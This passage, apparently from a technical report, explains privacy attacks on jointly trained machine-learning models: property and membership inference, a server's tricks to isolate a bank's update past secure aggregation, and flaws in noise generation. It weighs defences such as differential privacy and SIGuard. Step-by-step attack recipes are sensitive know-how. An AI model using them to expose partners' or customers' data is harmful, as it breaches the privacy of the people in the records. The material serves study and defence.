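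This shortcut fails in later rounds because the errors then differ from customer to customer. Melis, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, showed that an attacker can learn the connection from examples instead. The attacker is an ordinary participant that saves the joint model after each round and holds auxiliary data, some with the property of interest and some without. It computes updates on the saved models from batches of each kind and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. It then subtracts its own contribution from each round's result and applies the classifier to the remainder. The attacker could infer properties unrelated to the model's task. When the parties trained a model to recognise gender in photographs, for instance, it could detect the round in which a particular person first appeared in another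 party's pictures.

An attacker can also take an active part by training its own copy of the model to recognise the property alongside the agreed task. Its updates push the joint model towards separating records that have the property from those that do not, so the other parties' later updates reveal the property more clearly. According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), both attacks need only the knowledge that any participant has.

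The finished model combines the effects of every batch from every party. Each update contains only a small part of that effect, often with a known date, so an attacker can see when the make-up of a rival's data changes. For example, a bank that suddenly starts training on data from many young customers might reveal a marketing campaign.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of the parties' updates but no single update. Google introduced a widely used version in 2017 for training on phones. Each pair of parties first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

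Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 30, 45 and 20 for one weight and calculate modulo 101, as in the MPC example. A and B share the mask 17, A and C share 60, and B and C share 88.

| | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 30 | + 17 + 60 | 6 |
| Bank B | 45 | − 17 + 88 | 15 |
| Bank C | 20 | − 60 − 88 | 74 |
| Sum | 95 | 0 | 95 |

Each number the server receives looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds all three. This has far less overhead than running the whole training in MPC, because the protocol only performs additions.

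If C's connection fails, the masks it shared with A and B do not cancel. A and B can reveal those masks so that the server can correct the sum to 75. But if C's message was only late, the server would then hold both the message and the masks, and could compute C's value as 74 + 60 + 88 = 222, which is 20 modulo 101. The 2017 protocol therefore gives each party an additional mask of its own, and the other parties help to remove either this mask or the shared ones, but never both.

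The server and the participants still receive the sum of the updates in every round. With two banks, bank A can subtract its own update from the sum to get bank B's. With three, A learns the combined update of B and C, and if B is small or its data is ordinary, most of what stands out comes from C. Comparing rounds also helps isolate one party's update, since the sum changes when a party joins or leaves.

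A dishonest server can go further and isolate one party's update. It can fill the rest of a round with invented participants and subtract their updates, which it knows, from the sum. This is easier among millions of phones than among four hospitals that know each other. The server can also send different models to different parties, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in 2022. It gives A and C a neural network whose weights make every input to its ReLU functions negative, so they return only zeros. Nearly all the weights then receive no correction, so A and C send updates of almost zero. The sum is almost exactly B's update, even though the masks cancel correctly. The banks can prevent this second attack by comparing fingerprints of the models they received before training them.

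### Google's move to trusted hardware

Google has used federated learning on Android phones for years and has now moved part of it to trusted hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system and compares it with the old one. In the old system, phones computed updates and sent them through secure aggregation, with random noise to provide differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one contribution barely changes the probability of any output. Outsiders could not check what the server did afterwards.

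In the new system, phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it once. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to the programs named in a policy attached to the data. Google publishes these policies and programs in a public log, so outside experts can check that the training program adds the promised noise. Raw data therefore leaves the phone, whereas the EDPS credits federated learning with lower privacy risks because raw data stays on the device.

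The move made training faster and, in one case, more private. For a Japanese keyboard model, the old system took 38 days to use data from 8.5 million phones, about 24% of those available. The new one collected uploads from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used them all. For an English model, Google cut the privacy budget, the limit on how much the result may depend on one phone, to a third of its earlier value. Users typed as fast as before, and training took three weeks instead of two months. So far the models have had at most 10 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

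The operator still sees which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. Daly and colleagues would also like to hide which uploads are used, because they could then prove a stricter privacy guarantee with the same amount of noise.

The system runs on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, so it has the weaknesses described above. Google's own researchers helped find DDRop, Skyfall and the TDXRay leaks. The noise would help against an attacker who obtained the published models, but not against one who broke into the processor during training, when the data is unencrypted. Google sets the noise to hide a single phone among millions. A group of banks that copied this design could protect each customer, but the noise would barely hide a trait shared by 60% of B's customers.

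### When the parties hold different facts about the same people

So far each party has held complete records of different people. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same people, and usually only one party has the outcomes the model learns to predict. A bank and an online shop could use it to predict which of their shared customers will repay a loan, with the bank contributing incomes and the shop contributing purchases.

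Each party runs its own part of the network on its own features and produces a short list of numbers for each customer, called the intermediate output. The party with the answers combines these lists in a final part of the network, makes the prediction and sends back corrections. Because the parties have to match their customers first, the party with the answers receives a separate list for every customer from the other party, whereas an update in ordinary federated learning usually mixes many customers together.

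Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, showed early on that a party can reconstruct another's feature values from the trained model and its predictions. Bai (2026), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, extends the threat to aggregate information. Bai's attack uses only the size of each list, which is the sum of its numbers without their signs, so (0.5, −2, 1) has size 3.5. Customers with and without a given property tend to produce lists of different sizes. The attacker proceeds as follows:

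1. It collects 2,000 customers who have the property and 2,000 who do not, and obtains their intermediate results.
2. It mixes them into 200 artificial groups with known shares of the property, from 0% to 100%.
3. It trains a program to estimate the share from the sizes of the lists in a group.
4. It applies the program to 100 random samples of the real training data and averages the estimates.

In American census data, 66.2% of the people were men, and the party with the answers estimated that share with an average error of 1.9 percentage points. Guessing each person's sex and counting the guesses gave an error of 16.2 points. A party without the answers, which sees only its own intermediate outputs, came within 1.6 points. The attack does worse on rare properties: in a set of medical records where 2.7% of the patients were over 80, the error was 2.9 points, larger than the share.

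The attack also needs those 4,000 labelled customers. A shop that could survey a random sample of the shared customers would not need the attack, because the survey would reveal the share. The attack is most useful to a shop whose labelled customers are not typical of the rest.

Bai tested five defences. Adding noise to the corrections hardly helped until it damaged the model. Randomising everything the parties exchange raised the attacker's error in estimating the share of men to about 20 points, but left the predictions little better than chance. The most practical defence was for the victim to withhold half of the customers with the property, here the men, which raised the error to 14.8 points and left the model almost as accurate. But this lowers the share of men in the training data from 66% to about 49%, so the attacker probably still estimated the share in the training data fairly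 well, although that data no longer matched the victim's real customer base.

### What participants and operators see

The table compares the designs for parties that hold records of different people and receive the finished model with its parameters.

| Design | What a participant sees | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | The finished model and the size of the datasets | Random shares, unless the servers collude |
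| Trusted hardware | The finished model | Encrypted data, timing and memory accesses; possibly everything after a successful attack on the processor |
| Federated learning | The joint model after every round; with two parties, also the other's update | Every party's update in every round |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The joint model after every round, and so the sum of the others' updates | The sum of the updates in every round; a single party's update if the server cheats undetected |

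## Can individual records still leak from a securely trained model?

Individual records can still leak, because a secure protocol gives the banks the same classifier, apart from small rounding errors, as training openly on their combined files. Any traces of single customers that open training would leave in the parameters are therefore still there. Researchers call this memorisation, and attackers can use it to test whether a given record was in the training data, and sometimes to recover the record itself.

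### Recognising a training record

A classifier usually fits its training records better than new ones. It might give a launderer from the training table a probability of 0.99 for "suspicious", but give a very similar launderer who isn't in the table only 0.85. The gap is widest in an overfitted model, one that follows the details of its training records so closely that it does worse on new cases.

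Membership inference exploits this gap. In a 2017 version, the attacker uses auxiliary data to train several shadow models that imitate the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so it can train a second classifier to distinguish the outputs for members from those for non-members. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from 2022, tests one record at a time. The attacker estimates what models output for that record when they were trained on it and when they were not, then checks which case better fits the target's output.

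In *SIGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried five such attacks on models running under MPC, where the attacker sees only the encrypted model's predictions. Half of the test records had been in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Location30, a dataset about the places people visit, the best attack was right 99% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacks were right only 57% to 62% of the time with one common MPC framework.

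MPC programs only approximate softmax, the function that produces the final probabilities, and the resulting errors did not reliably weaken the attacks. Accurate approximations left the attacks about as strong as on an unencrypted model, and with the cruder formula from Mohassel and Zhang's SecureML, the best attack on CIFAR-10 improved from 60% to 87%.

These attackers only asked questions. A party that is willing to corrupt its own training data can make other parties' records easier to recognise.

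### Recovering the record itself

The best-known examples of extraction come from language models, which can complete a prompt with a passage from their training text. In 2019, researchers planted random sequences in training text and found that the models memorised them early in training. Standard remedies against overfitting did not help, and only training with differential privacy prevented memorisation. Two years later, some of the same researchers recovered pieces of real training text from a large language model.

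Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, notes that random sequences are likely to be outliers, which makes them easier to detect than typical records. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which membership attacks on pre-trained language models were barely better than guessing, while fine-tuned models were far more vulnerable. This is a concern for pooled projects, because organisations with private text would normally fine-tune an existing model.

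If a model was trained on tabular data, an attacker can use membership inference to extract records by testing guesses. Suppose the attacker knows everything in a customer's row except the income band, which has ten possible values. The attacker tests all ten versions of the row and keeps the one that seems most likely to have been in the training data. Rebuilding an unknown row with ten such features would take ten billion tests. Domingo-Ferrer compares this to guessing a cryptographic key, which becomes infeasible at around 64 bits of information, and concludes that such reconstruction is practical only for tables whose features have few possible values.

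### How much does a membership attack tell?

Domingo-Ferrer doubts that membership attacks reveal much in practice. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training set, and an attack indicates that a record with his age, sex, job and postcode was. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record may belong to somebody else who shares those characteristics, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover everyone, Alice already knew he was included. She could still hope to learn his income, but if several records match Neil and their incomes differ, she cannot tell which is his. Domingo-Ferrer adds that a review of many attacks found none that was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model without overfitting.

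The paper does make an exception for datasets whose members all share a sensitive condition. In a hospital's cancer dataset, membership is the diagnosis.

The argument about coincidences is strong for short table rows. It is even stronger for the two banks, because bank A would have to know a customer's row as bank B recorded it. It is much weaker for records that only one person could have produced, such as a medical scan. A hospital that once treated a patient may hold the same scan that another hospital used for training, and no other person's scan would be identical.

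A good guess about membership can also be enough to harm somebody, so researchers often measure how many members an attack finds while raising very few false alarms. On Location30, LiRA found nearly 10% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Suppose an equally good attack is run on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. It flags about 100 members and 99 non-members, so only about half of those flagged are members. If 20,000 are members, it flags about 2,000 of them and 80 non-members, so 96% of those flagged are members. An attack with a modest average success rate can therefore identify some members almost for certain, and the *Nature* study of medical models suggests that under-represented groups may be at higher risk.

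### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result. It applies to procedures that involve chance, such as training with added noise. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the procedure and S any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D₁, D₂ and S:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

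Since D₁ and D₂ can be swapped, neither probability can be much larger than the other. The privacy budget is ε (epsilon), and smaller values protect better. With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a customer's record as without it. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. A second parameter, δ (delta), allows for a small probability that this limit fails, and designers set it well below one divided by the number of records.

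Epsilon also limits what a membership attacker can learn. If the attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a customer is in the data, seeing the result can raise this to at most 73% with ε = 1, ignoring δ. The limit is 95% with ε = 3 and 99.97% with ε = 8. These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record, so real attackers usually learn much less.

Adding noise to a count is a simple way to meet the definition. If bank B publishes how many of its customers are high earners, one customer can change the number by at most 1. Random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough to hide that difference. With ε = 1, the bank might publish 30,001 instead of 30,000, which still puts the share at 60%.

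The definition is useful for training because further analysis of the result cannot weaken the guarantee, and because the budgets of several computations on the same data can be added up. However, the guarantee covers one record, and a person may have several. If a bank trains on single transactions and a customer has up to 20 of them, ε = 0.5 per transaction becomes ε = 10 for the customer. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 22 designs that combine cryptography with differential privacy, and only about a quarter protected all of a person's records together.

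### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The usual method is differentially private gradient descent. The gradient of a record is the correction it calls for before the learning rate scales it down. In the logistic regression example, the customer with features 2 and 1 had an error of −0.332, so the gradient is (−0.664, −0.332). Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random batch, including each record with a fixed small probability.
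2. It computes the gradient of every record separately and clips it. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. The example gradient has length 0.742, so with C = 0.5 it becomes (−0.447, −0.224).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to each number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ depends on the budget.
5. It divides by the batch size and corrects the weights as usual.

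Without clipping, one very unusual customer could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough to hide them. With C = 0.5 and σ = 1.18, a value that Capano and colleagues used for ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.59, which is more than any single customer can contribute. But if 200 customers in the batch each push a weight up by 0.4, they add 80 to the sum, and the noise barely matters. The model can therefore learn what many customers have in common while the noise masks each customer's contribution.

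The limit C has to be chosen carefully. In one of Capano and colleagues' tests, on handwritten characters, the model reached 79% accuracy with C = 1 and 82% with C = 3, but with C = 10 the noise was so large that the model was close to guessing.

Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget. Adding up the ε of all steps gives a valid but very pessimistic total. A more precise calculation uses the fact that each record is in only some of the steps. The total ε then grows roughly in proportion to the probability that a record is picked for a step and to the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps double it. This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know which records were in which batch, which is why Daly and colleagues would like to hide which uploads Google's system uses in each round.

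Clipping can be the slowest part of training under MPC. It requires a square root, a division and a comparison for each record, all on shares, and it prevents the servers from processing a whole batch at once. Capano and colleagues trained a small neural network with two servers on a fast local network. A batch of 500 records took 6.5 seconds without clipping and about 1,240 seconds with it. They recommend that parties first do more of the work on their own data, for example by extracting useful features, so that the servers only train a simple model. This made one earlier system about 100 times faster.

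### Noise that no party knows

Parties that combine differential privacy with MPC have to decide who draws the noise. If one party draws it all, that party can subtract it from the result. If each party draws part of it, each can still subtract its own part.

Parties can subtract their own noise from the result, so together they need to add more than the privacy guarantee requires. If up to t of n parties may pool what they know, the noise from the other n − t must be enough on its own, so each party adds noise with at least 1/(n − t) of the required variance. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses three servers that each add half the required variance, so if one subtracts its own noise, the noise from the other two is still enough.

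When each party trusts only itself, each must add the full amount of noise. Variances add up, so with ten parties the total variance is ten times that of jointly generated noise, and the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. With two parties, such as two banks, the standard deviation is only about 1.4 times as large. Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Efficient Secure and Private Multi-Party Deep Learning*, chose this approach because drawing noise locally takes hardly any time. With two parties, their protocol was 16 to 182 times faster than the best earlier one, which generated its noise jointly.

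In joint generation, the parties draw the noise under MPC, so it exists only as shares. In one method, each party enters random bits, and the protocol combines them into a whole number that no party knows. The protocol then compares this number with a public threshold. The result is a 0 or 1 held as shares, and the threshold determines the probability of each.

Three such coins can decide whether to include the values 1, 2 and 4, with probabilities of 0.378, 0.269 and 0.119. The included values add up to the size of the noise, so it is 5 if the first and third are included. With these probabilities, each size from 1 to 7 is 0.61 times as likely as the one before, which is the pattern Laplace noise requires. Two more tosses set the sign and adjust how often the noise is exactly zero. Each party sees only a random-looking share of each coin. The parties add the shared noise to the shared sum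 of gradients, and nobody can subtract it later.

Franzese, Fang and colleagues (2025) replace the coins with tables in *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning*. Each table lists possible noise values, with more likely values appearing more often, and the parties secretly pick a random entry. Combining several small tables gives a very close approximation of the intended distribution. With 16 parties on a local network, generating one noise value takes 0.06 seconds and 11.59 megabytes of traffic, compared with 13 to 50 seconds for the earlier method they tested.

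Each weight needs a fresh noise value in every step, so the two banks need 30,000 values to train a classifier with 30 weights for 1,000 steps. At Franzese and colleagues' two-party rate of 0.09 seconds and 0.72 megabytes per value, this takes 45 minutes and about 22 gigabytes. The banks could prepare the noise beforehand because it does not depend on the data. For simple models, they could instead add noise only once, to the finished weights. This does not work well for neural networks, because it is too hard to calculate how far one record can shift their weights.

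Another method draws noise of a standard size and multiplies it by a public scale. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, found that this can break the privacy guarantee. MPC programs store numbers as whole multiples of a tiny step, so multiplying the noise by 3 always gives a multiple of 3 steps. Suppose the true result is 5 steps without a certain customer and 6 steps with that customer, and the published result is 11 steps. The noise would have to be 6 steps if the customer was absent and 5 if the customer was present. Since 5 is not a multiple of 3, the customer was not in the data.

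Fu and Wang list six published designs with this flaw. They attacked two of them and succeeded almost 100% of the time whenever the scale was at least 2. The released code of both systems lacked the noise generator, so Fu and Wang rebuilt it from the papers. The attacker has to know both candidate datasets, as the definition of differential privacy assumes. The finding therefore refutes the guarantee but does not mean that an outsider could easily identify customers. Their corrected generator tosses all the coins in parallel and is up to 1,300 times faster than the flawed method over a slow connection.

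### What the noise costs in accuracy

Capano and colleagues trained a network with about 90,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 96.6% without noise or cryptography. The table gives its percentage accuracy with differential privacy.

| How the noise is added | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise without cryptography | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| MPC, joint noise | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| MPC, two servers that each add the full noise | 95.4 | 96.0 |
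| Federated learning, joint noise | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| Federated learning, 100 parties, up to 50 colluding | 80.0 | 87.7 |
| Federated learning, 100 parties, up to 99 colluding | 15.2 | 72.7 |

Two banks using MPC would gain little from joint noise, since the loss from adding the full noise twice was only 0.2 points at ε = 1. The loss grows with more parties. Capano and colleagues put it at about 5 points when ten parties each add the full noise. In a federated test with 16 parties, Fu and Wang found the model unusable at every finite privacy budget if each party trusted only itself.

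Handwritten digits are easy to classify. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, private gradient descent reached only 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1, a 2022 result cited for comparison in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026). The 2026 method reaches 82.96% with the same budget, but it protects only the inputs, not the labels. For the banks, the label "suspicious" is probably the most sensitive entry in the row. Money laundering is also rare, so the few confirmed cases in a batch add little to the summed gradient, and the noise is likely to obscure them more than it obscures ordinary customers.

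Domingo-Ferrer argues that such losses justify omitting differential privacy in many cases. This is reasonable for a large, well-generalising model trained on ordinary tabular data. It is harder to defend for hospital data, where knowing that someone's record was in the training set can reveal their diagnosis.

### Answers from an encrypted model

Wang and colleagues' attacks needed only black-box access, and SIGuard, their defence, alters the predictions before the user sees them.

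The model runs on three servers, each holding some of the shares. The model's owner also supplies a small network trained to act as a membership attacker. For each query, the servers search for a small amount of noise that makes this network's output about evenly split between member and non-member, without changing the most likely class. They do this on shares, add the noise to the model's scores, and send the user the resulting probabilities.

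SIGuard adapts an earlier defence, which stopped searching as soon as it had found suitable noise. Wang and colleagues noticed that the search took a different number of attempts for members than for non-members, so a user who colluded with one server could count the attempts and learn something about membership. SIGuard always makes the same number of attempts. With a larger step size, it needed 30 instead of up to 1,800.

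Against the 2017 type of attack, SIGuard lowered the success rate from 98.9% to 51.9% on Location30 and from 57.6% to 50.3% on CIFAR-10. It was much less effective against LiRA, whose success rate fell only from 71.7% to 71.0% on Location30 and stayed at almost 73% on a set of hospital records. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, but an attacker who noticed that this was worse than guessing could reverse every answer and be right 56% of the time.

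SIGuard does not reduce accuracy, because it never changes the most likely class. For the same reason, an attacker who uses only the class rather than the probabilities gets the same information as before. On a fast local network, SIGuard added 1.1 seconds to a prediction that took 3.3 seconds. Over a slower connection with 20 milliseconds of delay, it took almost two minutes for a single short answer.

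SIGuard also depends on the model staying encrypted, because a bank that holds the parameters can compute the original probabilities itself. Noise added during training is already part of the parameters, so it protects records whether a bank holds the parameters or only sees predictions.

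## How can one participant learn the make-up of another's data?

Noise that hides each customer barely changes the share of high earners, so bank A can still try to find out how many of bank B's customers earn above the threshold. When the two banks computed a pooled percentage, A only had to subtract its own customers. A classifier doesn't contain this percentage, so A has to work out how a different make-up would have changed the classifier. Researchers do this by training many classifiers on data whose make-up they know and comparing them. Early attacks used white-box access to the classifier's parameters, and later ones used only its answers.

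### Learning from the parameters

Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) introduced the basic method in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. The attacker builds datasets, half with a certain property and half without it, and trains a shadow model on each. It then trains a meta-classifier to predict from a shadow model's parameters whether the training data had the property. Finally, it applies the meta-classifier to the parameters of the victim's model.

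They tried this on speech recognition software, which describes each sound of a language by averages and variances calculated from recordings. They wanted to find out whether all the speakers in those recordings had an Indian accent, which the software does not store. The meta-classifier classified 91% of the sound descriptions correctly, and 97% when they used only the five sounds that differed most between accents.

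Their second target was a support vector machine that separates web traffic from the traffic of the internet's address directory. This kind of classifier draws a boundary between two classes and stores the training records closest to it. The team trained 70 of them, half with web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half with no traffic to it, and the meta-classifier sorted about 96% of the stored records correctly. This accuracy is less surprising given that the attacker was looking at actual training records. Both tests also compared extremes, and Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on such lopsided data would probably perform too badly for a commercial product.

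Neural networks don't store training records, and their parameters are harder to compare. The neurons in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any prediction. A layer of 12 neurons has 479 million possible orders, and two networks trained separately will almost certainly have different ones. *Lessons Learned* (2022), a later study of defences, notes that a meta-classifier reading the weights in their given order therefore has to find the same pattern in a different place each time.

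Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*, solved the problem of neuron order by treating each layer as a set. Their meta-classifier applies the same small function to each neuron's weights and adds up the results, so the order does not matter. In one case study, a network that recognises smiling faces leaked how attractive the people in its training photographs were. In another, the attack on a network that detects Bitcoin mining could infer whether its training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. That information would be useful to an intruder.

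Some of the accuracy that Ganju and colleagues reported came from the way they set up their tests. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, repeated the attack on a network that predicts income from US census data. The attacker had to tell whether 38% or 65% of the people in the training data were women. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy, and Suri and Evans came close to that with the original set-up, in which the attacker's records overlapped with the victim's. When they removed the overlap and kept the size of the datasets and the mix of high and low incomes the same, the accuracy fell to 62%, against 50% for guessing. The attack was still right 99.9% of the time when the attacker had to tell whether 0% or 87% of the people were white.

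The overlap made the original test unrealistic because bank A does not have B's records. The objection about the mix of incomes is less clear-cut. If B has more women and its mix of answers differs as a result, a real attacker would use that difference, provided the same connection holds among B's customers.

### Learning from the answers alone

With black-box access, bank A cannot see the model's parameters, so it cannot feed them to a meta-classifier. Zhang and colleagues showed that it can use the model's predicted probabilities instead, and that one participant in pooled training can learn the make-up of another's data this way.

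A classifier's answers depend on the make-up of its training data. Suppose that among customers with a certain age, occupation and number of transfers, investigators have flagged 2% of the high earners and 6% of the others. Income is not a feature, so the classifier cannot separate the two groups and gives everyone with this profile the average. If 33% of these customers are high earners, the average is 0.33 × 2% + 0.67 × 6% = 4.7%. If 50% are, it is 4%. The random order of the records in training could easily cause a difference this small. But the answers for other profiles also shift, each in its own direction, and together the shifts form a pattern.

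The attack therefore needs the answers for many customers at once. Suppose A and B each contribute 2,000 records, 33% of A's customers are high earners, and A wants to know whether the share at B is 33% or 67%. It proceeds as follows:

1. A takes auxiliary data, for instance 10,000 records of bank customers whose incomes it knows. By drawing from them repeatedly, it makes 100 practice datasets that could be B's, 50 with 33% high earners and 50 with 67%.
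2. It adds its own 2,000 records to each practice dataset and trains a shadow model on the result, using the training program that the banks agreed on.
3. It picks a fixed list of records, for instance 1,000 of them, and asks every shadow model to classify each one.
4. It joins all the probabilities from one shadow model into a single list, always in the same order, and labels the list "33%" or "67%". With 1,000 records and four classes, the list has 4,000 numbers.
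5. It trains a meta-classifier on the 100 labelled lists.
6. It sends the same 1,000 records to the real classifier, joins the answers in the same way and gives the list to the meta-classifier.

The order matters because each position in the list must refer to the same customer every time. Here is how the lists might look with four shadow models and three customers, where each number is the probability of "suspicious".

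| Model | High earners in the practice dataset | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model 1 | 33% | 0.046 | 0.310 | 0.120 |
| Shadow model 2 | 33% | 0.049 | 0.322 | 0.118 |
| Shadow model 3 | 67% | 0.041 | 0.335 | 0.121 |
| Shadow model 4 | 67% | 0.039 | 0.341 | 0.117 |
| Real classifier | unknown | 0.040 | 0.338 | 0.119 |

When there are more high earners, the first probability falls, the second rises, and the third is uninformative. A meta-classifier trained on these lists would give the first a negative weight, the second a positive weight, and the third a weight near zero. With these weights, it would output "67%" for the real classifier.

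The meta-classifier can be very simple. Logistic regression was enough for most of Zhang and colleagues' target models, and they used a small neural network when the target was a plain neural network. They chose the query records at random and think that choosing them more cleverly might improve the attack.

Access to a model's parameters, known as white-box access, does not always help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues also fed the raw parameters into a meta-classifier, in tests with an artificial attribute that they had linked to the classifier's task. This attack was 80% to 97% accurate against logistic regression but only 49% to 65% accurate against neural networks, probably because their neurons are interchangeable. A bank that holds the parameters can still run the queries on its own computer.

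A participant is better placed than an outsider to carry out this attack because it knows the training program and half of the training data. An outsider can use the same method on a model trained by one organisation by leaving out the step in which the attacker adds its own records.

### From the pooled share to the partner's share

The classifier is trained on the customers of both banks, so it reflects the share of high earners in the pool. A has 660 high earners among its 2,000 customers. If 33% of B's 2,000 customers are high earners, the pool has 1,320 out of 4,000, or 33%. If 67% are, the pool has 2,000 out of 4,000, or 50%. Telling whether B's share is 33% or 67% therefore means telling whether the pooled share is 33% or 50%.

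Given the pooled share p, A can solve for B's share b. With a for A's own share and n_A and n_B for the numbers of records:

b = (p × (n_A + n_B) − a × n_A) / n_B

For p = 50%, this is (2,000 − 660) / 2,000 = 67%. Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to do this calculation. Every shadow model is trained on the attacker's records plus other data, and its label describes only the other data, so the meta-classifier learns to correct for the attacker's records.

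Under this formula, if A's estimate of the pooled share is off by one point, its estimate of B's share is off by two points when the banks are equally large, and by three when A has 100,000 customers and B has 50,000. A small partner's share is therefore harder to estimate than a large one's, and adding more partners makes the estimate less accurate in the same way.

### How often the attack was right

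Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets:

- Health contains medical records, and the model predicts whether a patient will spend time in hospital.
- Adult contains US census records, and the model predicts a person's level of education.
- Crime contains statistics on American communities, and the model predicts the crime rate.
- Yelp-Health contains reviews of children's doctors and eye doctors, and the model predicts whether the rating was good.
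- Amazon contains products, linked if the same customer reviewed both, and the model predicts the average review score.

Each party contributed 2,000 records for Health and Adult, 200 for Crime, 1,000 for Yelp-Health and 5,000 for Amazon. The attacker made between 94 and 1,000 queries. Its own share was always 33%, and the victim's was 33% in half of the tests and 67% in the other half, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the attack's accuracy with and without the sensitive attribute in the training data.

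| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Attribute used in training | Attribute removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Gender | 61% | 59% |
| Health | Number of medical claims | 75% | 71% |
| Adult | Gender | 83% | 81% |
| Adult | Income | 98% | 96% |
| Crime | Divorce rate | 61% | 59% |
| Crime | Income | 78% | 60% |
| Yelp-Health | Doctor's specialty | – | 74% |
| Amazon, 2 classes | Product type | 86% | 72% |
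| Amazon, 6 classes | Product type | 62% | 63% |
| Amazon, 11 classes | Product type | 67% | 61% |

Removing the attribute, the obvious precaution, lowered the attack's accuracy by only two to six points in most rows of the table, because other columns carry much of the same information. In the census data, for example, income is related to age, occupation and marital status, so the parties would have to remove those as well. Removing the attribute was more effective for income in the Crime data, where accuracy fell by 18 points, and for Amazon with two classes, where it fell by 14.

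Zhang and colleagues write that the attack was always less accurate without the attribute. Their table has one exception, Amazon with six classes, but the difference of one point probably means nothing. There were two larger exceptions when they gave the attacker only 4,000 auxiliary records instead of 10,000. On Adult, accuracy rose from 73% to 76% when gender was removed from the training data, and from 84% to 91% when income was removed. Removing the attribute can therefore help the attacker, perhaps because the meta-classifier has fewer irrelevant numbers to process.

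Suri and Evans suggest judging an attack's accuracy by how many randomly chosen records of the victim would tell the attacker as much. For a choice between 33% and 67%, A would be right 67% of the time if it looked up the income of one random customer of B and guessed accordingly. With seven customers and a majority vote, it would be right 83% of the time, and with about 30, 98%. The weakest results in the table reveal less than one record would, and the strongest about as much as a small survey. Bank A might well be able to carry out such a survey by asking people on the street where they bank, but it is much harder to survey a competitor's sales records or a hospital's patients.

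The victim also benefited only modestly from the collaboration, as pooling raised its model's accuracy by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points over training alone. For the Adult data with income as the sensitive attribute, the victim gained 0.7 points, while the other party could infer with 98% accuracy which income group dominated the victim's records. The trade-off was better for the doctors' reviews, with a gain of 5.9 points and an attack accuracy of 74%.

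### Finer estimates

The size of a share is often more interesting than whether it is above or below half. To estimate the size, the attacker can make practice datasets for several possible shares and train the meta-classifier to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with five possible shares. For gender, the attack picked the right one between 44% and 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

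Suri and Evans trained meta-classifiers to estimate the share itself, with white-box access to a model trained by a single organisation. Accuracy varied widely. For a model that judges age from X-ray images of hands, the typical error in the share of female patients was about 3 percentage points. For the census model, the typical error in the share of women was about 23 points, compared with about 32 points for always answering 50%, so the attacker learned something, but not much. For the share of white people in the census data, the attack was hardly better than always answering 50%.

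They also tried attacks that take much less computation and need only the predicted class. In the simplest one, which uses no shadow models, the attacker takes two test sets, one for each possible make-up, and checks which the model classifies more accurately. A slightly more elaborate version uses 50 shadow models for each make-up to find which test set separates them better. The simplest attack worked nearly as well as this version on the X-ray images, but it was close to guessing for the share of women in the census data. On the census data, the more elaborate version often matched the meta-classifier, which takes much more computation.

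### A partner that joins later

Pooled projects often grow, and an attacker can compare each new version of the model with the last. Suppose banks A and B train a classifier together, and their pooled share of high earners is 50%. A third bank, C, of the same size joins, and the three train a new version. If the pooled share rises to 55.7%, C's share must be 3 × 55.7 − 2 × 50 = 67%. If it falls to 44.3%, C's share is 33%.

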